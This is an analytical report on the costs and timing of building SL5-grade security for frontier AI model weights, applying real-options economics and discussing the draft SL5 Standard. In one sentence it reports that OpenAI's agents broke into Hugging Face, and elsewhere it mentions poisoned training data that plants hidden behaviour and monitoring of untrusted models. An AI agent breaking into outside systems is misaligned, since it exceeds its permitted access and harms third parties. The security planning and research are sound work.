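Suppose a site costs $20 billion, of which $4 billion is for security, and the developer finishes two years early. At an annual return of 8%, it forgoes about $0.67 billion that the $4 billion could have earned elsewhere. At 25%, which may be more realistic for a company short of chips, it forgoes $2.25 billion. The split between security and other costs is an assumption, because nobody has published one.

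### Equipment that ages before anyone needs it

Accelerators lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same money. If a developer buys $1 billion of them, expects to use them for five years and leaves them idle for the first two, it wastes about $400 million. It could use them for ordinary work in the meantime, but a clean site needs new equipment with a known history, so the developer would then have to check or replace every device before the site opened.

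An early buyer may also get the wrong chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that an attacker who has taken over the server still can't read that memory. According to the standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for this, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. It is still uncertain whether suitable chips will exist in time. Because a manufacturer has to add the missing features before it sends the design to the factory, the developer should agree on them early and delay only the delivery.

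Buildings age more slowly, and some software benefits from an early start. RAND's SL5 benchmark strictly limits who may supply software, possibly to the developer alone. New in-house tools have had few users, so many of their flaws are undiscovered. A developer that writes its replacements for outside software early has years to use and test them before the site opens.

### A design that may turn out to be wrong

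Building early also means choosing a design before specialists agree on what works. If the RAND experts who thought SL3 was enough against every attacker are right, an SL5 site wastes money and slows research without making the weights safer. If those who thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation are right, the site won't protect against the attacks it was built to stop, although it would still stop weaker attackers.

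RAND found that experts agreed more on which measures belonged at each security level than on which contributed most to security. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about the measures likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of how useful those measures were also varied widely. A developer that wants to save money by dropping the most burdensome measures therefore can't tell whether they are essential.

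Suppose a planner gives a 15% chance that SL3 is enough, a 15% chance that nothing works, and a 70% chance that some set of SL5 measures would work. If today's list of SL5 measures has an even chance of being that set, the developer has only a 35% chance of building the right thing. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how doubts that each seem modest add up.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft with a long list of open questions. Some would be much more expensive than others to answer after construction.

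| Open question | What a late answer could cost |
|---|---|
| Does the network that holds the weights need its own rack, room or building? | Rebuilding, if the answer turns out to be a building |
| How much shielding do the racks need? | New racks, or money wasted on unnecessary shielding |
| Can anyone secure a network link between distant sites? | Having concentrated everything at one site for no reason |
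| Is vetting by a private company good enough? | Vetting staff again under a government scheme |
| How fast may data leave? | Little, if the hardware allows a new limit |

The right building also depends on the threat. The standard adapts American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets, and which rules apply depends on whether the developer fears only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, misbehaving models and theft of methods. A site designed only to prevent theft of weights and keys may need expensive alterations later.

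Waiting will not answer all of these questions, because a weak site looks the same as a strong one until it faces a serious attack. Ladish argued that hired testers cannot show whether a company has reached SL5, since they are not allowed to plant spies in it or compromise its suppliers. He thought only a state's own attackers could test it realistically. Nevo recommends first building small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. A mistake found in a pilot costs far less to correct than one found in a full-scale site.

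### How restrictions slow research

Under strict security, researchers need permission for things they now do freely, such as running certain experiments or using a new tool. If a monitoring system locks someone out by mistake, they have to wait until a colleague lifts the lock. Approval delays slow research more when experiments are short. If approval adds half a day to each experiment, a team that runs them one after another completes about 5% fewer when each takes ten days, and a third fewer when each takes one day.

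The lab also has to limit access to its newest models, since every person or AI agent with unrestricted access is another possible route for a thief. Researchers can discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams, so some will repeat work others have already done.

Large results files are a particular problem because they may reveal a lot about the weights. The developer may have to keep them inside the enclave, the SL5 standard's name for the isolated network that holds the weights. Even a harmless file can be too big to send out. At a limit of one megabit per second, a 10-gigabyte file would take up the whole connection for 22 hours. Researchers would have to analyse such data inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

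They may also lose the use of the newest models as assistants if the developer doesn't trust those models to work freely. METR estimates that AI speeds up work at Anthropic by a factor of 1.9. At that rate, a team that had to work without AI would be 47% slower, and the loss would grow as models improved. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* avoids much of this loss by providing confined environments for AI-led experiments outside the enclaves.

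### Why safety research may suffer more

Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on the strongest model available. Researchers train it in different ways, look for bad behaviour that their monitoring misses, and test methods for getting useful work out of a model they do not trust. They have no general theory that could replace these experiments, so they need broad access to the model that the developer most wants to lock away. Because they run many short experiments, approvals delay them the most.

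Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the clearest case. It needs direct access to the weights, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places it inside the enclaves, where interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher there cannot type a command, look at the result and try another, because every program has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs. Outside the enclaves, AI models can run experiments using code that humans have not fully reviewed. Routine capability research could therefore slow down less than interpretability.

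The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Developers also train frontier models inside an enclave, so capability researchers face the same rules for their most important runs. Safety researchers can develop a method on a weaker model outside the enclave, then test it on the strongest one. But this does not help if the behaviour they want to study appears only in the strongest model. A developer that introduces restrictions too early could therefore delay the research it needs to learn how dangerous its models are.

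### How large the slowdown is

No AI developer has published a measurement of how much such restrictions slow its research, and there seems to be no usable figure from classified research either. Thiergart said dividing up information as strictly as American government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but gave no number.

OpenAI has tried restrictions considerably milder than those SL5 would impose on researchers. When it was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the policy. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported claims that the restrictions had made it harder for teams to work together and had slowed development. Neither account includes an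 estimate of the slowdown.

A more measurable delay came in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training for models it meant to release and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its earlier pause on much of its Astra and cyber research was also still in effect. This delay came from adding security in a hurry, which is different from the daily slowdown of working under it, so if anything it is evidence for preparing early.

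### Training in one building

The rules on where weights may be kept could cost even more than the approvals. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each enclave to be in a single facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data has to be moved on encrypted disks.

When several sites train one model together, each site computes corrections to the weights from its share of the data, and the sites then combine them. A full set of corrections can be about as large as the weights themselves, so the sites would have to exchange disks by courier. Current methods combine corrections far more often than a courier could deliver them.

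The standard warns that training across several sites may therefore be infeasible or require a very different approach. Its one example of such an approach, labeled speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange corrections on disk once a day.

Suppose a developer has 40% of its chips at its largest site. If it can train its strongest model only there, a run that would take 100 days on all its chips takes 250. The other sites can still do separate jobs, such as experiments on less sensitive models.

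The developer doesn't suffer this loss until it applies the rule, but it chooses its sites years earlier. It can reduce the loss by concentrating new capacity in one place, which makes the search for land and electricity harder. If specialists then find a safe way to link distant sites, that harder search will have been unnecessary.

### Lost ground and lost staff

Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders do not follow. How far it falls behind depends mainly on how much the security restrictions slow its research, which nobody has measured. Two unnecessary years of restrictions would put the company nearly five months behind if they slowed all its research by 20%, about five weeks behind if they slowed all of it by 5%, and about seven weeks behind if they slowed only a third of it by 20%.

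Dean estimated the American lead over Chinese developers in 2025 at around six months, so losing five months would be serious. Rules for all American developers would protect each of them from losing ground to domestic rivals, but not to foreign ones.

A developer can recover some of the cost. Nevo suggests that developers could use pilot sites to run sensitive work for government clients. A company that already has a secure site would also be a more attractive partner if the government decided to back a single AI project.

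It's unclear how many employees would leave. Thiergart said in 2025 that leading engineers would not want to move to data centres in the desert. The *SL5 Standard*, which she later co-wrote, partly solves this by allowing secured offices in cities such as San Francisco. But people in those offices would work without wireless devices or video calls, and normally without windows. Staff at the higher vetting levels would have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those at the highest level would face restrictions after they left. It's still unclear how to vet the industry's many non-US employees to the same standard.

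Restrictions introduced years too early could drive people to leave and take with them some of the methods the restrictions were meant to protect.

### Costs a developer can put off

Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying them all at once, and argues that this does not in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right, because restrictions take little of researchers' time until they are in force. But staff need some practice before then. If the developer introduced every restriction on the same day, its security team would face a flood of requests for exceptions, so it has to try out the new procedures on a few teams first.

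Restrictions that slow research can cost much more than spending on security too early. In the earlier example, having $4 billion of security ready two years too soon costs about $0.33 billion a year at an 8% return. If the developer spends $10 billion a year on research, slowing all of it by just over 3% costs as much. At a 25% return, the slowdown would have to be about 11% to match the cost of building early. A 20% slowdown would waste $2 billion of research spending a year, so a developer that has built too early can avoid much of the loss by leaving the restrictions off.

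Running an SL5 site has other, less obvious drawbacks. RAND's benchmark ranks security so far above availability that it forbids engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. It also requires a model to take the same time over every answer, which delays answers that would otherwise be quick. Lost encryption keys can't be recovered, so a careless mistake could destroy the developer's only copy of something valuable.

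| Cost | When it begins | Can the developer avoid it by preparing without activating? |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up in buildings | Construction | No, but it can build only the slow parts early |
| Ageing accelerators | Delivery | Mostly, by ordering the features early and the chips late |
| Alterations if the standard changes | Construction | Partly, by leaving disputed details until last |
| Concentrating capacity at one site | Choice of site | No |
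| Approvals, narrow access and limits on results | Activation | Yes, apart from trials |
| Loss of training across several sites | Activation | Yes |
| Slower repairs and answers | Activation | Yes |
| Staff who leave | Vetting and activation | Mostly |

Vetting takes time, so it has to begin before activation, but it also expires. The *SL5 Standard* requires repeat screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Anyone the developer vets two years too soon must be screened again before the site is needed. The developer should therefore set up the procedure early but screen most people only when activation is close.

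## When waiting pays and when it does not

A developer that doesn't know when it will need SL5 can keep its money and decide later. Economists call this a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest once it knows more. The option has value, and the developer gives it up by starting to build, so it can be better to postpone a project even when the project is worth more than it costs.

Waiting has this value only when the investor cannot recover the money after spending it, time will reduce the uncertainty about whether the project is worthwhile, and the investor can delay without losing the opportunity. A developer that could resell an unneeded secure site for what it had paid would risk little by building at once, and one that would learn nothing by waiting would have no reason to delay.

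### Why benefits should exceed costs by a margin

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government should build the canal if its benefits exceed the cost of construction plus the lost value of the park. But the government can postpone the canal and still build it next year, whereas it cannot restore the ecology after building. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

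Their model shows how large the margin should be. Let V be the present value of a project's benefits, which drifts up or down at random, and F its fixed cost. The investor can wait as long as it likes, and the project starts working as soon as the investor pays for it. The best rule is to invest when V first reaches

F × b / (b − 1)

Here b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + ab = r, where a is the average yearly growth of V, σ² is the variance of that growth and r is the interest rate. Suppose V has no trend, the interest rate is 2% and σ² is 0.02, so V typically moves about 14% a year. Then b is 2, and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the benefits only equal the cost today, investing at once gains nothing, but the option to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

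The margin shrinks when delay is risky. McDonald and Siegel also show that the risk of a project's value suddenly dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the chance of such a drop is 10% each year, the investor in the example should invest once the benefits are 1.33 times the cost. A developer that has not yet protected its first dangerous model faces a similar risk, because protecting the model is worth much less after a state has copied it.

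McDonald and Siegel's final version (1986) assumes risk-averse investors with diversified holdings, and still finds that it can be reasonable to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the idea into a general theory. Real companies seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty.

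### A month's wait in a security budget

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's well-known 2002 model of security spending covers how much to spend but not when. A company calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the loss it would cause. Each extra dollar of security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before. For the two types of security they analysed, the company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss.

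Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn added timing in 2003, using an invented company with $1 million to spend on security consultants. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats the example. The consultants charge $1 million for the year, with no refund and no discount for starting a month late. They would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will learn which after one month.

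If the company hires the consultants now, it saves an average of $1.44 million over the year, a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires them only if the savings are high. It then gains $1.2 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $600,000. Waiting is better by $160,000, because the company is unlikely to lose much in one month and avoids paying for consultants who are not worth their fee.

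Better information can remove the reason to wait. Gordon and colleagues next suppose that the company joins a group whose members report their breaches to each other, and can therefore predict the savings with 85% accuracy. It should now hire the consultants at once if it predicts high savings, and wait the month if it predicts low ones. Its average gain rises to $646,000. Hiring at once makes sense only if the prediction is right more than 72% of the time. AI developers could benefit similarly from sharing what they know about attacks, since a fairly reliable warning would justify starting before the threat was certain.

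Companies often do wait. In four case studies of major breaches, Gordon and colleagues found that the victims raised their security spending immediately afterwards. The retailer Target, for instance, brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards. This fits a wait-and-see policy, but a company that had neglected security would probably have done the same.

### Growing threats and missing controls

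In the 2003 example, the size of the threat is fixed. In *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, Tatsumi and Goto (2010) let the threat rise or fall over time. They find that a company facing a rising threat should spend more but later, while one facing a falling threat should spend less but immediately. More efficient security technology is a reason to spend earlier.

The result for rising threats seems backwards, but McDonald and Siegel's formula has the same property. If V grows by 1% a year instead of staying level, the investor should wait until the benefits are 3.4 times the cost, not twice. The project will be worth more later, so the investor loses less by keeping its money for now. An AI developer whose attackers improve every few months would be wrong to delay slow projects for this reason, because the formula assumes that the investor can still get the full benefit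 immediately once V is high enough.

*Rational Theory of Information Security Battle* (Goto and Tatsumi, 2016) adds an attacker who also chooses when to act and may strike while the defender is waiting. In many of its calculations the defender can still invest first, because attackers have no incentive to attack a target that offers a small gain. But they respond quickly when the gain is large or the defences are weak, so a company with frontier model weights and roughly SL3 protection has little reason to expect that it can invest first.

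Sometimes a firm has to wait because the protection it needs does not exist yet. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) models a firm that earns a steady income from a project while the cost of attacks fluctuates at random. New security controls arrive at random times that the firm cannot influence. The firm can close the project permanently, or suspend it and restart once a control is available.

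Uncertainty about the cost of attacks makes the firm wait longer before closing for good, because the cost may fall again. With the numbers Chronopoulos and colleagues use, a firm that faces no uncertainty should close when the cost reaches 27. If the cost typically moves by 20% a year, their formula raises that threshold to 45. But the prospect of a new control makes the firm suspend the project sooner, because it may be able to reopen with better protection.

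For an AI developer, the equivalent of suspending the project is holding back a dangerous model until its protection is ready. One missing control is the sealed device for holding weights that RAND recommended in 2024. In the theoretical model, new controls arrive whatever the firm does, but a manufacturer may never develop this device unless AI developers order it. A developer that waits for the device without ordering it may therefore help delay its development.

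### Spending that can change at any time

Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model a company that can continuously adjust its rate of security spending instead of making a single large purchase. The spending improves security immediately, but the improvement fades as the technology ages.

In a model by Callegaro and colleagues, attacks come in clusters because each one temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of their illustrations, each attack directly leads to an average of 0.6 more. The company sees every attempted attack and can raise its spending when attacks become more frequent. They report that adjusting spending this way does significantly better than a fixed budget or a policy that treats attacks as independent.

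The main difference from the earlier models is that the company decides only how fast to spend and can reconsider the next day, so it never has to make an irreversible choice between acting now and acting later. This describes monitoring, patching and emergency response reasonably well, but not a secure data centre, because a developer that sees a burst of attacks in March cannot have a new building by April.

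### When construction takes years

A long construction time weakens the case for waiting, because spending more cannot quickly make up for a late start. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that must decide when to build new plants. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year, but unpredictably. Unused capacity costs $100 per kilowatt a year, and a shortage costs $250.

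They compare a company that faces almost no uncertainty about demand with one that faces a great deal. If a plant takes one year to build, the company with uncertain demand starts about a year later than the other. If a plant takes eight years, the company with uncertain demand starts slightly earlier.

The reason is that the company worries about both building a plant nobody needs and running short of power. If it could build a plant overnight, any shortage would be brief, so it would worry mainly about paying for an unneeded plant, and more uncertainty would be a reason to wait. But when construction takes eight years, a company that underestimates demand is short of power for years. For an AI developer, an empty secure site is like unused capacity, and a dangerous model without adequate protection is like a shortage.

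The effect at eight years is small, so a long construction time removes most of the reason to wait but gives no strong reason to hurry. In a version of the model with a zero interest rate, Bar-Ilan and colleagues find that uncertainty does not affect the start date once construction takes longer than about ten months. They also report that Bar-Ilan and Strange reached a similar result about timing in 1996 with a more standard investment model.

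Later research shows that the result depends on the project. Maoz (2008), *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modifies the 1996 model and finds that if a project takes long enough to build, some uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. If the project is quick to build, uncertainty always discourages investment. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, finds that the usual case for waiting fails if the project is easy enough to reverse or its value grows fast enough. A developer can't easily reverse an SL5 site, but the site's value could grow very fast as models become dangerous. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to postpone a slow project, though these results don't prove that a developer should start now.

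### Damage that nobody can undo

In the Everglades example, only building is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a similar argument in 1974 for preserving natural areas, saying that when one choice does permanent damage, keeping the other choice open has extra value.

Building AI security now and waiting to build it can both be irreversible. A developer that builds too early cannot recover all the money it spent, but it loses at most the price of the programme plus the burden of any restrictions it has switched on. If it builds too late and its weights are stolen, it cannot get the copy back, and the harm has no such limit, especially if the thief passes the copy to others.

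The same argument can therefore support waiting or starting early, depending on which loss is larger. An analyst who assumes that the construction cost can't be recovered, but that the developer can make up for a late start by spending more, counts only the irreversible loss that favours waiting.

### A billion-dollar example

Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion. There is a 40% chance that the dangerous capability arrives at the end of year three, and a 60% chance that the developer never needs the programme. The developer will know which after one year. If it starts the programme now, it pays $1 billion in either case.

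If the programme takes one year, the developer should wait. It will then pay only if the capability is coming, so its expected cost falls to $0.4 billion, and the protection will still be ready a year early. If the programme takes two years, the developer still loses nothing by waiting, because the work will finish just in time.

With a three-year lead time, a developer that waits has no protection until the end of year four. If the capability arrives, the developer's most dangerous models are exposed for one year. Call the expected loss from that exposure X, the cost of the programme C and the chance of arrival p. Waiting costs p(C + X) on average and starting now costs C, so waiting pays only if

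X < C(1 − p)/p

Here that limit is $1.5 billion. If X were $1 billion, waiting would cost an average of $0.8 billion and would be the better choice. If X were $3 billion, waiting would cost an average of $1.6 billion, and the developer should start now.

| Chance that the capability arrives (p) | Waiting pays if X is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | $19 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion |
| 40% | $1.5 billion |
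| 45% | $1.2 billion |
| 75% | $0.33 billion |

The formula also works for a developer that is already late. If the lead time is five years, the developer faces two years of exposure even if it starts now, and three if it waits a year. Waiting still adds one year of exposure, so the limit doesn't change if each year of exposure causes about the same loss.

When to stop waiting depends heavily on the forecast. The 75% row matches the chance of a three-year project being late on Kokotajlo's median, and the 45% row matches the chance on Lifland's. The 5% row matches the corrected figure for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which forecast a later milestone. On these figures, the loss that should make a developer stop waiting is 57 times as large if it trusts the panel rather than Kokotajlo.

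### What belongs in X

Nobody has published an estimate of X. One could estimate it by multiplying the chance of a theft during the exposed year by the harm the theft would do. With the illustrative 15% yearly chance of a lasting intrusion, and assuming every such intrusion led to a theft, X would reach $1.5 billion if a theft did $10 billion of harm.

The estimate of harm has to include damage in later years. If a stolen model did $2.5 billion of damage a year for four years before defences caught up, the total would be $10 billion, even though the exposure lasted only one year. A developer that counted only the first year's damage would put X at less than $0.4 billion and wrongly decide to wait.

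A developer can avoid the exposure by not training the dangerous model until the site is ready. X is then the cost of the pause, including lost sales and research. This limits the loss if the developer is willing to pause, but it has to decide to do so before it trains the model. A company that expects its next model to earn more than $1.5 billion in a year would still do better to start the programme now.

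### If the need comes later instead of never

The example assumes that the developer never needs the programme if the capability doesn't arrive in year three. This exaggerates the value of waiting, because most forecasters expect the capability to arrive eventually. Suppose instead that it arrives in either year three or year six. If it arrives in year six, a programme started now is three years early but still useful.

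At an interest rate of 8%, paying $1 billion after one year is worth about $0.93 billion in today's money, and paying it after three years about $0.79 billion. Waiting therefore costs

0.4 × ($0.93 billion + X) + 0.6 × $0.79 billion

or about $0.85 billion plus 0.4X. This is below $1 billion only if X is less than about $0.38 billion, a quarter of the original limit. Ageing equipment and the risk of choosing the wrong design would raise the limit again, since both add to the cost of being early. A developer that can pay for just the slow first stages has less to lose from starting.

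The result in the original example depends mostly on the assumption that the need may never come. A planner should therefore ask both how likely the capability is to arrive soon and how long the programme would have to wait if it did not.

### Who bears the loss

The formula gives the right answer for a company only if X includes everyone's losses. If a state uses stolen weights to attack hospitals or help build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no connection to the developer. The developer still has its own copy of the model and can keep selling it.

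If the developer bears 10% of the loss, then with the original numbers it will prefer to wait whenever the total loss from the exposed year is below $15 billion. For society, waiting is worthwhile only if that loss is below $1.5 billion. Between those amounts, a developer that considers only its own finances will wait when it should not.

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies do consider mainly their own finances. Executives told Gordon and colleagues that they gave little, if any, weight to losses outside the firm when setting security budgets. The four case studies also suggested that even major breaches usually do little lasting damage to a company's financial performance. An AI developer may care more about the public than a retailer does, and a theft might bring heavy regulation, but neither is a reliable substitute for paying the full cost of the theft.

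### Whether a year of waiting brings an answer

Waiting is most useful when the uncertainty will end soon. In Stokey (2016), *Wait and see*, firms postpone investments while they are uncertain about a one-time change in tax policy, because they expect to learn the outcome soon. Once they learn it, they carry out the postponed projects. No comparable decision will settle when AI becomes dangerous.

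Some warnings come, but they may come too late for security work that takes years. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber capability in about seven months. If the developer in the original example waits until it gets seven months' notice and then starts the three-year programme, its models are exposed for 29 months. Waiting then pays only if each year of exposure costs less than about $0.62 billion. If the developer never recognises the warning, the exposure has no fixed end.

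A developer may not be able to tell whether the capability has arrived, as Anthropic's unclear June judgement on novel biological weapons showed. The invented company in the 2003 example learns its true savings after exactly one month, but an AI developer could wait a year and have little more than new, disputed test results.

Waiting teaches a developer more about the design. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* will go through further revisions, and manufacturers will announce which security features their next chips have. But a developer has to build something to answer some of the open questions. *Investments in Information Security* (Herath and Herath, 2008) includes this kind of learning in an options model, in which a company invests and then updates its estimates with actual data on e-mail and spam. Similarly, a developer would learn from a small pilot site how much the restrictions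 slow research.

### Thefts that nobody notices

A wait-and-see policy also depends on the defender seeing attacks. Chronopoulos and colleagues describe the 2003 approach as waiting for a non-catastrophic incident and then investing. This is sensible for a retailer that suffers many small frauds, but for a developer with a dangerous model, the first serious incident might be the theft it most wanted to prevent.

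The developer might also miss that theft, so a year in which it notices nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is making a serious effort to steal its weights, that such an effort would succeed within a year 40% of the time, and that it would notice a quarter of successful thefts. If it notices nothing for a year, its estimate of the chance that a state is making a serious effort should fall only from 50% to 47%.

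Smaller incidents can still be useful. For example, when outsiders used Mythos Preview through contractor access, Anthropic learned of a weakness it could fix quickly. But such incidents mostly reveal gaps in ordinary security and provide little evidence of whether an intelligence service is already spying on a lab.

### Whether the opportunity stays open

The consultants in the 2003 example charge the same fee if hired a month later and can start at once, but secure data centres are less likely to remain available on the same terms. For instance, a developer that asks for security features too late for one generation of chips may have to wait for the next.

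In Stokey's model, firms all invest when the uncertainty ends, which creates a temporary boom. If several AI developers wait for the same warning, they may all try to hire the same specialist builders, order the same hardware and ask the government to vet their staff in the same few months. If the rush added a year to the three-year programme, a developer that had waited one year would be exposed for two years instead of one. Waiting would then pay only if each exposed year cost less than $0.75 billion.

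## Splitting the commitment into stages

A developer can also buy its security programme in parts. Much of the slowest work, such as designing the site and agreeing features with a chip maker, costs little compared with the buildings and doesn't restrict anyone's research. A sensible middle course is to pay for that work now and postpone anything expensive or restrictive. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, applies a similar test to government measures, which should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk never arrives.

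Developers should not wait for any of this before starting on SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer can introduce in six to twelve months. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report.

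### Four stages

The table divides the $1 billion programme with a three-year lead time into four stages. The costs and times are illustrative, because nobody has published a breakdown.

| Stage | What it buys | What the developer keeps if plans change | Cost | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and supplier agreements | Drawings, agreed chip features, places in suppliers' schedules | The designs, but perhaps not the deposits | $0.05 billion | Two and a half years |
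| Site and pilot facility | Land, permits, access to power, a small working site | A site fit for an ordinary data centre, and the pilot | $0.10 billion | Two years |
| Full construction | Shielded buildings, separate networks, chips | Buildings and chips for ordinary work, but not the extra cost of security | $0.75 billion | Six months |
| Activation | Screened staff, weights moved in, restrictions in force | The freedom to lift the restrictions, but not the lost research time | $0.10 billion | None |

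The developer can recover much of what it spends on a site, because land with permits and a power connection is valuable even to a developer that never needs SL5. Such land lets a data centre open sooner, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. Leaving a finished site idle would also be expensive, because an empty data centre earns nothing.

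Security has to be part of a facility's design from the beginning. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that building in security features at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same point when it argues for a bold commitment now. A staged plan can meet this requirement if the developer postpones construction but not the security design.

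Activation comes last because it brings the restrictions that slow research.

### The task force's six-month goal

The SL5 Task Force has the most developed plan of this kind. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to. An earlier description, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave three to six months. Neither document explains how the task force chose its number, so six months is a goal rather than an estimate from an engineering plan.

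Cheap preparation is not enough to meet the goal, because a developer is unlikely to build, equip and inspect a shielded data centre in six months. The site has to be standing before the decision. In the table, a developer reaches that position only after spending $0.9 billion of the $1 billion. By then, it has mainly put off the burden on its researchers. The first $0.15 billion only shortens the programme by one year.

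The developer also needs its ordinary security in place. If it is still below SL3, reaching that level could take six to twelve months by RAND's figures, which is at least as long as the whole activation period.

Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, covers only requirements with long lead times. It leaves out most of the controls in existing high-security rules, although SL5 also requires them, so a developer could meet every requirement in the draft and still be well short of SL5. The task force has promised to map the standard's requirements to the US Defense Department's rules for secret data in later revisions. It updated the document on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

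### What a developer has to choose early

Chips come first, because their maker cannot add security features once the design has gone to the factory. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the manufacturer to build a secret identity key into each accelerator's hardware, so that the chip can prove what it is and which firmware it runs. Each accelerator must also encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

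The purchase contract should let the developer test a sample before accepting delivery. The standard suggests checking that the server cannot read the accelerator's memory and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

The developer may be able to solve one problem without the manufacturer's help. An attacker who controls the server could string together small, individually permitted operations until they leak data. The standard describes chips that accept operations only in an approved order. If the manufacturer refuses to build such chips, the developer can instead combine the operations into larger blocks, check each block in advance and allow nothing else, though this would make its own software harder to write.

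Buildings come next, because the security rules affect where they can stand. Under the American rules that the standard adapts, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is outside locked containers, or within fifteen if it is locked away. A running data centre would presumably fall under the five-minute rule, so a remote site would need its own guards. Cables that carry traffic from the enclaves out of the secure area also need hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted, and this is a reason to put buildings close together.

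Inside, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and the standard calls for electromagnetic shielding to be built in from the start as far as practical. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

The first supplier contracts also have to bind subcontractors to the security requirements. A developer that leaves this out will have to renegotiate with companies that already have its order.

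Finally, the developer needs an organisation that can screen people. The standard divides staff into five sensitivity levels and requires two people from the highest level to be present in a secure area at all times. Staffing one area this way takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays, illness or escorting visitors. Before it can appoint them, the developer has to write the disclosure forms, train interviewers and set up an insider-threat team.

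### What the draft leaves open

The task force marks three questions as especially important. Two are whether private vetting is good enough and whether anyone can secure a network link between distant enclaves. The third concerns data that an attacker has prepared to plant hidden behaviour in a model or make it misbehave. According to the standard, developers must hold all outside data in a physically separate area until they have screened it, but the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

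A developer can therefore build the holding area early but cannot yet buy a reliable detector to put there. The standard includes the cheap precaution of recording which version of the detector checked each piece of data. When a better detector appears, the developer can find and recheck the data that passed the weaker one.

Other open questions hold up particular stages. Before construction, the developer needs to know whether separate secure areas can share power, cooling and fire suppression, and who will certify the buildings. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify them, but leaves open whether such a certificate gives any real assurance. A government that later insists on its own inspection may demand alterations.

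Before activation, the developer has to find out how closely it may legally monitor its employees. The draft says privacy law in California and Illinois may limit this monitoring.

Like the task force's draft, the US standards agency's guidance is still changing. The agency published a first draft, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July 2026, and comments closed on 25 September. It is voluntary for private companies, but the final version may become part of government contracts, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A developer that hopes to sell to the government would benefit from keeping its drawings easy to change until the final text appears.

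### Nevo's pilot facilities

In his essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo says the US government should pay for the early stages. A feasibility study would first look at whether existing buildings could be converted, what a new one would require and which legal powers the project needs. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models, and move on to full-scale sites only after the pilots had worked. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

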